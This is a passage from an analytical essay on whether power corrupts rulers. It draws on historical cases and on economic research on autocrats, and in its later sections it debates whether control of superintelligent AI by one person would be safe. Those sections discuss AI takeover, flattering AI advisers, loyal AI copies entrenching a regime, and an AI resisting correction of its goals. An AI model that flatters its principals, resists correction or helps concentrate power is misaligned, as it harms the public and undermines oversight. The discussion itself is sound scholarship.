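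These figures measure how long regimes survived, not how well they behaved or whether their leaders changed. Levitsky and Way also define a social revolution as one that violently overthrows the old state and transforms society by force, which they consider incompatible with liberal democracy. Their list therefore excludes movements that used gentler methods.

### Mandela and the African National Congress

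One of the missing movements is the African National Congress (ANC), which fought white minority rule in South Africa and had an armed wing. It won the country's first election open to all races in 1994 with 63% of the vote, and Nelson Mandela became president after 27 years in prison. In 1995 the Constitutional Court struck down changes he had made to a law on local elections, and he publicly accepted the ruling. He left office in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed him two.

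Nobody forced Mandela to leave office, so his character deserves some of the credit. But he never had unchecked power. The ANC came to power through negotiation, and it inherited working courts, an army with white commanders and an economy that needed investors. It also fell short of the two-thirds majority that would have let it write the new constitution alone. Mugabe gave similar speeches about reconciliation in 1980 and faced similar limits, but he removed them as soon as he could. Mandela's case is good evidence that some leaders accept limits they might have weakened, but it doesn't show how a good man would act without any limits.

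The ANC's conduct worsened after Nelson Mandela left office. A judicial inquiry found extensive corruption during Jacob Zuma's presidency, from 2009 to 2018. Yet when the party's vote fell to 40% in 2024, it accepted the result and formed a coalition. Thirty years in government had made the party behave worse, but had not destroyed the checks on its power.

### Daniel Ortega, twice

Nicaragua, which is on Levitsky and Way's list, shows that revolutionaries sometimes give up power. The Sandinistas, a Marxist-influenced guerrilla movement, overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza in 1979. They censored the press and forcibly moved indigenous communities, but the Catholic Church, private businesses and opposition parties survived. In February 1990 their leader, Daniel Ortega, lost a presidential election to Violeta Chamorro by about 14 points. He conceded, and handed over power in April.

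Ortega lost two more elections. He then made a pact with a rival party to change the law so that a candidate could win in the first round with as little as 35% of the vote. He won with 38% in 2006, returned to office in January 2007, and has stayed in power since. The Supreme Court let him run again despite a constitutional ban, and his party later abolished term limits. In 2018, police and armed supporters killed more than 300 people while crushing protests. Before the 2021 election, his government arrested seven people who hoped to run against him, including Chamorro's daughter.

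| | In the 1980s | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Nine commanders shared control | Ortega and his wife, Rosario Murillo, took control |
| Elections | Foreign observers watched the 1990 vote closely | Loyalists ran the electoral authority |
| Money | Soviet aid was shrinking and the economy had collapsed | Venezuela supplied cheap oil for about a decade |
| Armed threat | The United States backed a rebel army, the Contras | No rebel army threatened the government |

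Ortega gave up power when keeping it would probably have meant more war and ruin, and kept it when he could do so safely. Checks on his power explain this better than the idea that he began as a democrat and was slowly corrupted. The Sandinistas had expected to win in 1990, so his decision to hold the vote is weak evidence that he was willing to lose. Before leaving office, Sandinista leaders also transferred state houses, land and businesses to themselves and their supporters.

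The comparison is still imperfect. Ortega was 44 when he left office and 61 when he returned, and he may have learned from losing the 1990 election never to risk a fair one again. By the time he returned, many of the Sandinistas who cared most about democracy had left his party, which removed a check on him and changed the people around him.

### Whether evolution makes would-be rulers sincere

Most of these revolutionaries seem to have believed what they said before they won. In October 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary reason for this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* and an essay he published the day before.

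He suggests that among our ancestors, a man who gained power could use it to take more food and wives, and so have more children. But nobody would support a man who announced this plan, and people are not perfect liars, so a man who honestly believed that the old chief was corrupt and the tribe needed a new one would be more persuasive than one who was pretending. Once in charge, he would enjoy power and start to feel that he deserved its rewards, even though he had never plotted to abuse it. Evolution would have favoured both the honest indignation and the later self-indulgence because men with both left more descendants.

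If so, a person's sense that their own rule would be best for everyone is weak evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky compares the human mind to "corrupted hardware" and draws a principle from this: "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". Someone following this principle would disregard their own conclusion that they should rule, even when it feels most convincing.

The theory predicts that revolutionaries will talk about the cause in private much as they do in public, and that after they win, their conduct will drift towards what benefits them and their families. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, has said that the Soviet archives fit the first prediction, because communist leaders used the same ideas behind closed doors. The evidence on the second is mixed. Ortega made his wife vice-president, and their children ran television stations. But Lenin had no children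 and lived modestly, and the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly so soon after taking power that long rule could not have changed them.

Experiments show that people come to believe what suits them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, randomly assigned them to argue for one side, and paid them for guessing accurately what a judge would award. Students on the injured rider's side guessed about $14,500 more than students on the other side, a bias that cost them money. The gap was about half as large when students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, so the bias seems to have affected how they read the evidence.

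That supports the claim about self-deception, but not the claim that it evolved to help people seize power. Yudkowsky accepted that his story might sound like speculation and that it fits poorly with hunter-gatherer bands, which tend to stop anyone from dominating the rest. A man in such a band might have had few chances to become a chief with many wives. The Lausanne money games also suggest a simpler process. Most leaders who took their followers' money had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not. They may have just given in to temptation, though nobody asked whether they had changed their minds.

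Civil war explains part of what the revolutionaries did, without assuming that power corrupted them. Frightened governments tend to kill people, and the Cheka killed more as the danger grew. But the war cannot explain why the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly before the worst of the fighting, or why they banned factions after it.

Ideology explains those decisions better, as a comparison with Georgia suggests. The Mensheviks, who had once belonged to the same party as the Bolsheviks, governed Georgia after the Russian Empire collapsed. They were also Marxists facing war and economic ruin, yet they held a competitive election in 1919 and kept an elected parliament until the Red Army invaded in 1921. They did use brutal force against rebels in South Ossetia, and democracy was easier for them because they won about 80% of the vote. But they had also long believed that socialists needed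 democracy, while Lenin believed that his party understood the workers' interests better than the workers did.

Revolutions also favour secretive and ruthless people, because those traits help during years of hiding from the police. Stalin rose in the party partly by organising robberies to fund it. When the five Central Committee members resigned in November 1917, the people most troubled by one-party rule gave up their votes on it, and most of them soon came back on Lenin's terms.

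Ideology and selection therefore explain the Bolsheviks better than an evolved appetite for power does, while Ortega's later career fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well. Yudkowsky's rule is sensible even if the biology is wrong, because someone misled by a doctrine feels as certain as someone misled by ambition. He also claims that a well-designed AI would have no more tendency to be corrupted by power than to bleed, because that tendency comes from human genes. The Bolshevik case casts doubt on this claim, since Trotsky's argument against the assembly did not depend on a lust for power. Anyone, human or AI, who was sure of knowing what the people would want and thought elections too slow to show it could have reached the same conclusion.

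## How often absolute rulers have governed well

Some unelected rulers seem to have governed well, although the Bolsheviks, who were sure they knew better than voters, governed terribly. The argument for a benevolent dictator is also serious. Voters may punish a government that asks them to consume less now so that it can build ports, schools and power stations. In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (2020), Rizio and Skali add that elected politicians have to please lobbies and follow the public mood. A capable ruler who cared about the country could ignore these pressures and do what worked.

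### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

People who make this argument usually point to Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. When Singapore left Malaysia in 1965, it had almost no natural resources and bought much of its water from its neighbour. Income per person rose from about $500 a year then to about $12,000 in 1990, roughly a fivefold rise after inflation. By 1990, infant mortality had also fallen by about three-quarters, and nearly nine in ten households owned their homes, mostly government-built flats. Lee also let investigators pursue his own ministers. One minister, who killed himself after being questioned about bribes in 1986, had asked to see Lee, but Lee refused to meet him until the investigation was over.

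Lee was much harsher towards opponents. In 1963 the security police arrested more than 100 left-wing politicians, trade unionists and others. Chia Thye Poh, an opposition legislator arrested in 1966, was detained for 23 years without trial. Newspapers needed a government licence, and Lee sued his critics for defamation. From 1968 to 1981, his party held every seat in parliament.

Even so, Lee's power had limits. He thought educated women should have more children, so in 1984 his government gave the children of some graduate mothers priority in school admissions. Many voters resented this. His party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points that December, and the government dropped the policy the next year.

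The courts restrained him less. Singaporeans could appeal to judges in London, who found in 1988 that Singapore's courts had done a "grievous injustice" to the opposition leader J. B. Jeyaretnam. The government restricted such appeals the following year.

Economic pressure was probably a stronger check. Singapore depended on trade and on foreign companies, which could build their factories elsewhere. Its neighbours were much larger, and Indonesian agents had set off bombs in the city before independence. If Lee had looted the economy, he would soon have run out of money to defend the country.

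Rizio and Skali's source on political systems places Singapore in a middle category, largely autocratic but with some democratic features. Lee's record therefore shows that a ruler can govern well with weak political checks and strong economic ones, but it is much less informative about rulers with no checks at all.

### Paul Kagame's Rwanda

Rwanda is a more disputed case. Paul Kagame led the rebel army that ended the 1994 genocide, and he became president in 2000. Since then, the death rate among young children has fallen by about three-quarters, and official figures show the economy growing by about 7% a year. Kagame, who is still president, won 99% of the vote in 2024, and a constitutional change could let him stay until 2034. United Nations investigators reported that his troops massacred Hutu refugees in Congo in the 1990s. His former intelligence chief, who had become a critic, was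 strangled in a Johannesburg hotel in 2013. Rwanda's government denies responsibility for these killings.

Some researchers also doubt the economic record. Rwanda's government said that poverty fell from 45% to 39% between 2011 and 2014, but several outside analysts concluded from the same surveys that it had risen. The World Bank sided with the government. Rwanda also had a great deal of foreign aid while it was recovering from a catastrophe. In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), Easterly points out that developing countries in general grew quickly from 2003 to 2008, so Kagame should not get all the credit for Rwanda's growth in those years.

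### How much one ruler matters

It is hard to tell from a single country whether its ruler caused its success. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so growth may change when they leave even if they had no effect on it. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy.

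Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before each leader's death with growth in the five years after, then ranked that change among the changes in the same country at other times. The changes around leaders' deaths tended to be unusually large, in one direction or the other. If leaders made no difference to growth, these changes would be no more extreme than those at other times.

Jones and Olken found that replacing an average leader with one who was better by one standard deviation, a typical gap between leaders, raised economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats, the increase was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy 23% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. They found no detectable effect in democracies, and the strongest effects where autocrats faced no political parties or legislature. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under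 Mao and 5.9% a year after his death.

This supports the idea that autocrats can do more good or more harm than democratic leaders. On average, growth barely changed when a leader died. Jones and Olken also tested Acton's claim that power corrupts. If leaders became worse the longer they ruled, growth should have improved more after the deaths of long-serving ones, but neither a leader's age nor their time in office predicted the change in growth. This counts against studies that find economic decline over long reigns, though a ruler can become crueller without slowing the economy.

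Easterly thinks these results overstate what one person can do. Using the same data, he found that about 65% of the unusual growth after a leader's death disappeared over the following five years. Other things can also change around the time a leader dies. Mozambique's economy recovered after President Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, but foreign aid also rose sharply, and the civil war ended in 1992.

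### Counting the successes

Rizio and Skali counted how many autocrats had exceptional economic records. They compared growth under each of 661 autocrats, from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, with a common benchmark. They called a record exceptional only if it differed from the benchmark by more than ordinary variation could easily explain. Even if rulers made no difference, about 2.5% would look exceptionally good by luck, and another 2.5% exceptionally bad.

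| Growth under the autocrat | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally good | 2.5%, or about 17 rulers | 3.3%, or about 22 rulers |
| Exceptionally bad | 2.5%, or about 17 rulers | 6.8%, or about 45 rulers |

The number of autocrats with exceptionally good records was consistent with chance, but the number with bad records was not. Even the successful autocrats mostly seem to have been lucky in their timing, because growth was no faster after they took power than before, while growth fell under the unsuccessful ones.

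More than 3% of autocrats may have governed well, because growth in autocracies swings so much from year to year that a ruler could do moderate good without standing out. The split was also more even in the strictest autocracies, where 4.7% of rulers had exceptionally good records and 5.8% had exceptionally bad ones. Still, if benevolent dictators were common and effective, the number of good records should have exceeded the number expected by chance by more than it did.

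Easterly explains that people might still believe in benevolent dictators because most of the fastest-growing developing countries were autocracies. Of the 102 developing countries he counted, income per person grew by more than 4% a year from 1960 to 2008 in ten, and nine of those were autocracies. But 89 of the 102 were autocracies, so only about 10% of autocracies grew that fast, compared with one of the 13 democracies, or about 8%. In ten other autocracies, incomes shrank by more than 0.5% a year.

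The failures also get less attention. The New York Times published an average of about 42,000 articles on each successful autocracy over those years and 5,700 on each failed one. Some of this gap reflects China's size, but readers will still remember the successes more easily. People also tend to credit leaders for results they did not cause. In an experiment that Easterly describes, small groups coordinated better than large ones, and observers attributed the difference to the groups' randomly chosen leaders.

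Democracy seems to be better for growth on average. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues compared countries that became democratic with those that did not, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for each country's earlier economic performance. They found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% in the long run, apparently through more investment, more schooling and better health. Eberhardt re-examined the evidence in a comment on the paper and found that the result was sensitive to which observations he included. His own method still showed a benefit, but about half as large.

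The Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty* describes research by Christopher Blattman and colleagues on 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. Autocracies with organised parties, legislatures or military constraints on the ruler grew about as fast as democracies, and the economic harm from autocracy was concentrated where one person dominated. The most successful autocracies may therefore be poor evidence of how an unchecked ruler would govern. Easterly similarly thinks that China's success after Mao may owe more to a ruling elite that outlasted individual leaders than to Deng Xiaoping's good intentions.

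### Growth that exists only on paper

All these comparisons rely on economic figures, which autocrats can falsify. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Martinez checked official figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Richer places usually give off more light, which a statistics office cannot easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, even after Martinez allowed for other differences between countries. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%.

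At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grew by 3% a year would report about 4%. After 20 years, it would claim that its economy had grown to 2.2 times its original size, when it had grown to 1.8 times. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez says autocracies avoid inflating figures outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, and exaggerate investment and government spending instead.

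Light is an imperfect measure, and an average is weak evidence about any one country. Singapore's trading partners, for example, could check much of what it reported. But if autocrats generally exaggerate, exceptionally good ones may be even rarer than Rizio and Skali found.

### Kings who inherited power

Dictators usually have to fight for power, so their records reflect the kind of people who win such fights. Hereditary monarchs provide a partial test of what happens without that selection, because most of them were born into the job. They did not need unusual ambition or ruthlessness to reach the throne, though they still differed from ordinary people because many grew up expecting others to obey them.

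*History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, studies monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It builds on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century biologist who graded monarchs' intellectual ability and how well their states did. Woods judged that the state did well in 143 of 339 reigns, badly in 104 and neither in 92. That is a better record than we would expect if power made every ruler govern badly. But Woods counted military strength and territory as well as the condition of the people, and not all of these monarchs had unchecked power.

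Woods might also have called kings able because their countries prospered. To get round this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used differences in how inbred rulers were, since inbreeding can harm a child's mental development. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing this, so some heirs were less able than others for reasons unrelated to how their states were doing. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was the son of an uncle and niece, and earlier marriages between relatives made him slightly more inbred than a child of two siblings would normally be. He did not talk until he was 4 or walk until he was 8, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who was much less inbred, chose capable ministers, and Spain prospered.

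Across the states, a one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability led to 16% more territory and 14% more people living in the state's towns by the end of the reign. Abler rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. The results were similar when Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding from marriages before the parents' generation, so it is unlikely that the results arose because troubled dynasties chose to marry relatives.

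Where parliaments or other institutions substantially limited monarchs, a monarch's ability made almost no difference to territory or town populations. England did better under able monarchs than under incapable ones before 1600, but not afterwards, as parliament grew stronger. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that parliaments may have protected northern European states from the effects of royal inbreeding. But a country whose parliament could restrain an incapable king like Carlos II would also have gained less from a capable one like Carlos III.

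The study provides little evidence about whether power corrupted these monarchs. Woods tried to grade their ability without considering morality, and a clever king can conquer his neighbours without treating anyone well. The study does show that even without a struggle for power, people under an unchecked ruler depend heavily on who that ruler happens to be.

### Marcus Aurelius and his son

For absolute rule to stay good, each good ruler has to be followed by another. Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the Roman Empire from 161 to 180, is perhaps the best example of a man who took the moral dangers of power seriously. In his private notebook, the *Meditations*, he warned himself not to let being emperor change him. When a general rebelled in 175, Marcus spared most of the rebel's supporters. His rule was harsh by modern standards, and officials executed Christians during it, but historians have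 long counted him as the last of five good emperors in a row.

Each of the first four had adopted a capable successor, partly because none of them had a surviving son. Marcus had one, Commodus, and made him co-emperor at 15. Commodus ruled alone from the age of 18. After a plot against his life, he had many senators killed and left the government to favourites, one of whom sold public offices. He fought as a gladiator and renamed Rome after himself. Conspirators had him strangled in 192, and civil war followed.

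If Marcus Aurelius had passed over Commodus, he might have caused a civil war sooner, since Commodus would have been an obvious leader for anyone who opposed the chosen heir. Marcus had enormous power and apparently good intentions, but no safe way to ensure that the next emperor shared them. Even if four in five rulers were good, the chance of five good ones in a row would be only about one in three.

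### Rulers who gave up power

The best evidence that someone can resist the attractions of power is that they gave it up when they could have kept it. Romans told the story of Cincinnatus, a farmer whom the Senate made dictator in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army. He won, resigned 16 days into a six-month term and went back to his farm. The historian Livy wrote this down more than 400 years later, and much of it may be legend.

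George Washington's case is much better documented. In 1783 some of his officers, angry that Congress had not paid them, discussed defying it. Washington talked them out of it and resigned his command that December. He later left the presidency after two terms, though the Constitution then set no limit. But he never had unchecked power over the United States, and he might have failed if he had tried to take it.

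Washington did have nearly unchecked power over the people he enslaved, and he kept it for life, though he was admirably willing to give up political power. While he was president in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania law let enslaved people whom their owners brought into the state claim their freedom after six months. Washington sent people out of the state before the six months were up, and tried to recover a woman named Ona Judge after she escaped. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

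Other rulers who stepped down have mixed records. Sulla gave up his dictatorship of Rome around 80 BC, after having thousands of his enemies killed. The emperor Diocletian retired in 305, two years after he began a severe persecution of Christians. Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in 1979, handed it to an elected government within four months, and took it back two years later. He eventually held elections and left office in 2001, when he reached his term limit. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan introduced democracy although many of his subjects did not want it, and abdicated in 2006, but in the 1990s his government had driven tens of thousands of Nepali speakers out of the country.

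Most of these rulers had a safe and comfortable life to go back to. Sulla had settled loyal veterans across Italy, Washington had a large estate, and the king of Bhutan passed the throne to his son. Some had other reasons to leave. Diocletian, for example, was in poor health. Several also had a rule or custom that set when they should leave. Some had treated people far better than others while they ruled, so willingness to leave office is not a reliable sign of kindness.

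Nobody seems to have made a full count of absolute rulers who gave up power, so it is hard to say how rare they are. Versteeg and colleagues found that most presidents who reach a term limit do not seriously try to stay. Many of them would have failed if they had tried, so a useful count would include only rulers who could have stayed safely. If 10 of 1,000 absolute rulers gave up power, the share would be 1%, but if only 50 could have stayed safely, including those 10, it would be 20%.

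The famous cases could make giving up power look rarer or more common than it was. People remember Cincinnatus because giving up power seemed extraordinary, which suggests that it was rare. But history books may leave out people who quietly turned down the chance to become dictators, and some rulers who claimed to leave freely may have been about to lose power anyway.

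## Whether control of superintelligent AI would remove the causes of corruption

Even the rulers who gave up power had depended on soldiers who might have turned on them, and they knew they would die. Someone whose superintelligent AI gave them a decisive advantage might face neither danger. That would remove some of what made past rulers worse, but it could strengthen other causes.

In 2026 Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, argued the hopeful side in an online debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising to answer the other. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligent AI that simply obeys its owner. At the end they still disagreed about whether, if somebody did, it would be worse for one person or a small group to control it or for many people to each have powerful AI of their own.

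### Herd's case for secure power

Herd accepts that powerful people have usually behaved badly, but blames the struggle for power rather than power itself. Rulers who lost power were often killed, sometimes along with their families, so rulers did terrible things to keep it. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), the long version of his argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he proposes that power nobody could take away would instead "purify" its holder.

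He starts by claiming that nearly everyone, including most people psychologists would call psychopaths, wishes others more good than harm. People's circumstances heavily influence their behavior and, over the years, change their character too. The best circumstances would be complete safety, plenty of everything, and a loyal adviser that tells the truth. A ruler in that position could make everyone rich just by asking the AI, so even slight goodwill would be enough.

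Herd attributes most of the suffering under past rulers to incompetence, ignorance and greed. He estimates that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as deliberate cruelty. Leopold II, for example, wanted rubber, and American settlers wanted land. Herd writes that in the last decades of Russian serfdom, nobles exploited their serfs mainly to stay rich, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. He admits that everything he knows about serfdom comes from asking AI models, so the example illustrates his theory more than it supports it.

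A secure ruler would also have decades or centuries to think. Herd expects that critics would call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and that the ruler would ask the AI whether they had a point. The AI would flatter the ruler only on request, and the ruler would remember asking, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. Herd thinks most people who reflected in this way would end up wanting everyone to be free and well off, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects.

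Herd puts the chance of a good or very good future under one such ruler at 90–99%. He gives a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible one, which would happen if a sadist or someone without empathy took control. These are his personal judgements, and he says his uncertainty is large. He also concedes that the early years could be rough, that leaders collect flatterers, and that they may tell their AI to flatter them too. This concession matters more than he suggests, because a ruler could make the most important decisions in those early years.

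### The replies

cousin_it answers that subjects have usually fared worse as the gap in power between them and their ruler grew, and cites Leopold's treatment of Belgians and Congolese. A ruler with superintelligent AI would not need anyone to collect rubber, but people whom nobody needs can suffer even more. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it drove them off their land. A ruler with land to spare might still not want the people on it. With advanced technology, the ruler could create new creatures that made better company, or keep a few favourite humans and discard the rest. No dictator in history could replace a whole population with one made to order.

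cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser. Rulers have always preferred yes-men, and governments already object to AI that second-guesses them. With a flattering AI, a ruler could drift towards seeing other people as less important or less real. Herd replies that an AI clever enough to outwit the world could hardly flatter by accident, because good strategy depends on telling truth from wishful thinking. But that does not cover flattery the ruler has asked for. In the chatbot experiments, people tended to think the AI that agreed with them was unbiased, so a ruler might ask for a more "balanced" adviser and get a flatterer without realising it.

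Other participants questioned Herd's psychological assumptions. One argued that comfort breeds complacency, because people often take up the hard work of self-improvement only when something in their lives feels wrong and they can no longer distract themselves. Superintelligent AI could supply endless distractions. The commenter imagined giving such an AI to a three-year-old, who would get everything they asked for and would face difficulties or mature only if they asked to. Few people would expect that child to grow up wise.

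Another pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape the whole culture to secure admiration. Herd agreed that social standing would still matter, but thought the easiest way to win approval would be to improve people's lives. He added that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this need not do much harm. This seems to conflict with his essay, in which he calls direct control of people's thinking obviously evil and relies on rulers to avoid it.

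In a comment, a critic summed up the essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried." The critic argued that decent people are those who leave a weaker person's purse alone when they could easily take it, so removing the temptation does not make anyone decent. Herd answered that a ruler who could not profit from hurting people would only need to have more empathy than sadism.

The critic has the better account of character, but Herd could still be right about conduct, since a thief with no use for money may never steal again. Herd's argument works best for things machines can produce. Rulers have also wanted obedience, admiration and sex, which they get from other people, and factories would not make those plentiful in the same way. Herd expects a ruler who was not a sadist to prefer willing company, but plenty of past rulers who could have had it did not insist on it.

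### The seven causes, tested one by one

| Cause | What a decisive advantage would do to it | Evidence that the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Worse people seek and win power | Leave it in place, because the contest comes first | Weak for ordinary leaders; a few terrible examples for tyrants |
| Power lowers restraint | Leave it, and probably strengthen it | Fair for worse conduct in small experiments; weak for changed character |
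| Long tenure | Strengthen it, but remove the incentive to loot before leaving | Good for the final-term incentive; weak for changed character |
| Flattery | Make it avoidable, if the ruler wants the truth | Good that frightened officials lie; fair that people prefer AI that flatters them |
| Fear of overthrow | Remove the danger, though perhaps not the feeling | Good that rulers had reason to fear; poor that safety made them kinder |
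| No longer needing the ruled | Strengthen it as far as it can go | Fair, though the rulers and states compared differed in other ways |
| Belief in a great cause | Leave the belief and remove the obstacles to acting on it | Fair, from a small number of revolutions |

Herd's argument is strongest when the cause of corruption is fear. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no practical reason to purge generals or start a war to keep them busy. But the fear would go away only if the ruler also felt safe. Stalin went on killing long after he had beaten his rivals. A ruler also can't easily check the loyalty of an AI much cleverer than they are, so a suspicious ruler could still suspect the AI and anyone who might have tampered with it.

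Rulers who need voters and taxpayers have a reason to look after them, but need was also why Leopold's agents tortured people. Someone who needed nothing from anyone would have no reason to build schools or run a forced-labour camp.

On selection, Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in powerful positions. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are outright sadistic towards most others, so his upper figure of 10% allows for such people to be at least ten times as common among the likely winners as in the general population. Davidson's argument about who would be willing to seize power suggests that the figure could be higher if the winner took control by force.

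Lowered restraint is the biggest problem for Herd's theory. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) explains corruption in almost the opposite way to Herd. On this account, most people have both good and selfish motives, and their friends, customers and colleagues reward the good ones and punish the selfish ones. Because people are not very good at hiding their motives, it is often easier to become decent than to fake it. Someone with enough power no longer faces these rewards and punishments, so their selfish motives can grow.

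Cotton-Barratt concedes that absolute power would at least end the need to do unethical things to gain more of it, so he and Herd agree that competing for power can make people worse. They disagree about what happens once other people's pressure is gone. Herd thinks mainly of pressure from rivals, who make a ruler harsher, and Cotton-Barratt mainly of pressure from everyone else, who keep a person considerate.

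The existing evidence favours Cotton-Barratt. According to approach-inhibition theory, freedom from punishment loosens restraint. In separate studies, powerful people behaved less ethically when their power was stable and less selfishly when they had to explain their decisions. But the people studied all returned to ordinary social pressure afterwards, so this research provides little evidence about the effect of living without it for centuries.

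A decisive advantage would not weaken a ruler's belief in a cause, unless perhaps the ruler had an honest AI and was willing to believe it. cousin_it imagines a ruler who sincerely wants to help everyone and so forces gay people into conversion therapy, or tries to create a new kind of human being as the Soviets did. Another participant joked that good rulers would never use torture, only "incentives" for bad people to improve, and that if these made bad people's lives hell, it would be their own free choice. The Bolsheviks closed an elected assembly because they were sure they understood the people better than the voters did.

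### Safe leaders and cheap generosity

The money games in Lausanne are the most direct evidence that insecurity is not the sole cause of bad behaviour by the powerful. The leaders were anonymous and had nothing to fear, yet many of them took their followers' money. Herd could reply that an hour of safety does not undo the habits of an insecure life, but then nobody knows how many years of safety would be enough.

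The same games are much weaker evidence about a world of abundance, because a leader could get more points only by leaving the followers with fewer. A superintelligent AI might let a ruler be generous while giving up far less. If it made the world economy 1,000 times as large, a ruler who kept 99% of everything and shared the remaining 1% equally among today's population would give each person ten times today's average income. None of the experiments tested whether people with power over others are kind when they have to give up almost nothing.

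This is Herd's strongest point. cousin_it replies that powerful people have a small urge to lord it over others as well as a small urge to help them. Someone who would spend 1% of an enormous fortune on kindness might spend another 1% on domination, and abundance makes cruelty easier too. cousin_it adds that rich countries could easily prevent much of today's homelessness but haven't, which suggests that people do not reliably give even when they can spare the money. But no single person today has the power to end homelessness with one instruction to an AI.

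Whether control of superintelligent AI would remove the causes of corruption depends largely on whether the ruler's own wants could be satisfied. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. Someone who wanted palaces, good health and interesting friends would soon have enough, and could give the rest away without noticing the loss. But some people might have a use for everything. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) gives the examples of someone who wants to fill space with copies of themselves and someone who wants to keep it untouched by humans. Every star such a ruler gave to others would be a loss to them, however many they controlled.

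### A ruler who need not die

Death limits how long any tyrant can rule, but it also ends the reigns of good rulers. When Marcus Aurelius died, Rome passed to his son Commodus, who ruled badly. If advanced medicine stopped ageing, a good ruler would not need a successor, but people could no longer count on a bad ruler dying of old age.

A ruler's values could outlast them even without such medicine. Human supporters become disillusioned, grow old and raise children who disagree with them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a regime could instead store a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never drifted. AI systems could also enforce an agreement forever, even if everyone who signed it came to regret it. People might also alter their own minds. A religious believer could make their faith much harder to lose, then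 never want to undo the change, and do the same to their children.

Herd doubts that a secure ruler would fix their values permanently, because doing so would mean giving up freedom. But revolutionaries have often cared more about their cause than about their freedom to abandon it later. A ruler who took Acton's warning seriously might even do it with good motives, to keep power from corrupting them. This would protect good intentions, but it would also prevent the ruler from correcting mistaken values, and even a sincere ruler could not tell by introspection whether their values were mistaken.

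Herd hopes that a long reign will make moral improvement likely, since a ruler with centuries to spare needs to embark on serious moral reflection only once. The commenter who warned about complacency pointed out that the ruler might first make some other drastic change to their own mind, after which they would never want to reflect. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the ruler sets out to become a better person, and a 3% chance of a change that rules this out. One or the other is almost certain to happen within two centuries, but the good one comes first only about a quarter of the time, and a longer reign would barely improve those odds.

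Even a ruler who wants to improve might do so slowly. Stefan Torges subtitled a November 2026 essay for Forethought "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." An AI could explain every known moral argument to its owner in a few weeks, but if the owner's character takes decades to change, the owner may settle the most important questions before it does.

Rulers who can edit their own minds could also lose the conscience that held some of the Lausanne leaders back. Herd expects rulers to ask their AI how to become happy and fulfilled, and thinks that happy people almost never abuse those in their power. But guilt makes people unhappy, so a ruler who asked to feel better might lose the guilt that had kept them from abusing others, even if they had no wish to become cruel.

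### Whether anyone could be trusted

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma for anyone building AI that surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. If the AI does not do what its makers want, it may take over. If it does, the people it obeys could dominate everyone else. They write that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

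They base this on whose wishes the AI serves, not on evidence about rulers. If it serves only one group, nothing limits how badly it might treat everyone else, because it gives their wishes no weight. The danger would disappear, at least in theory, if the AI served everyone whose interests matter morally. But they think that in practice, many current methods for making AI behave as intended also make it easier for a malicious owner to use, because the owner can use the same training for any goal.

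Herd's estimates do not really contradict them. One can expect a person to rule well and still not trust that person with an irreversible decision. Even on Herd's optimistic figures, a 1% to 10% chance of a horrible outcome makes trusting a single ruler an enormous gamble.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish two ways an AI could match its owner's goals. It could adopt the goals its owner has today and keep them, or it could keep adjusting to whatever the owner wants. If power corrupted the owner, an AI that kept adjusting would help carry out the worse goals. An AI that kept the original goals would not, and they think it would be harder to misuse. But if the owner found a mistake in those goals, the AI might resist correction, and the danger of an AI takeover would return.

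### One ruler, several or millions

Herd's other reason for accepting a single ruler is that he thinks the alternative is worse. If almost everyone had AI that could design new weapons and build still more powerful AI, the most vicious person might strike first and win. He compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. More people racing to build it would also raise the chance that one of them loses control of theirs.

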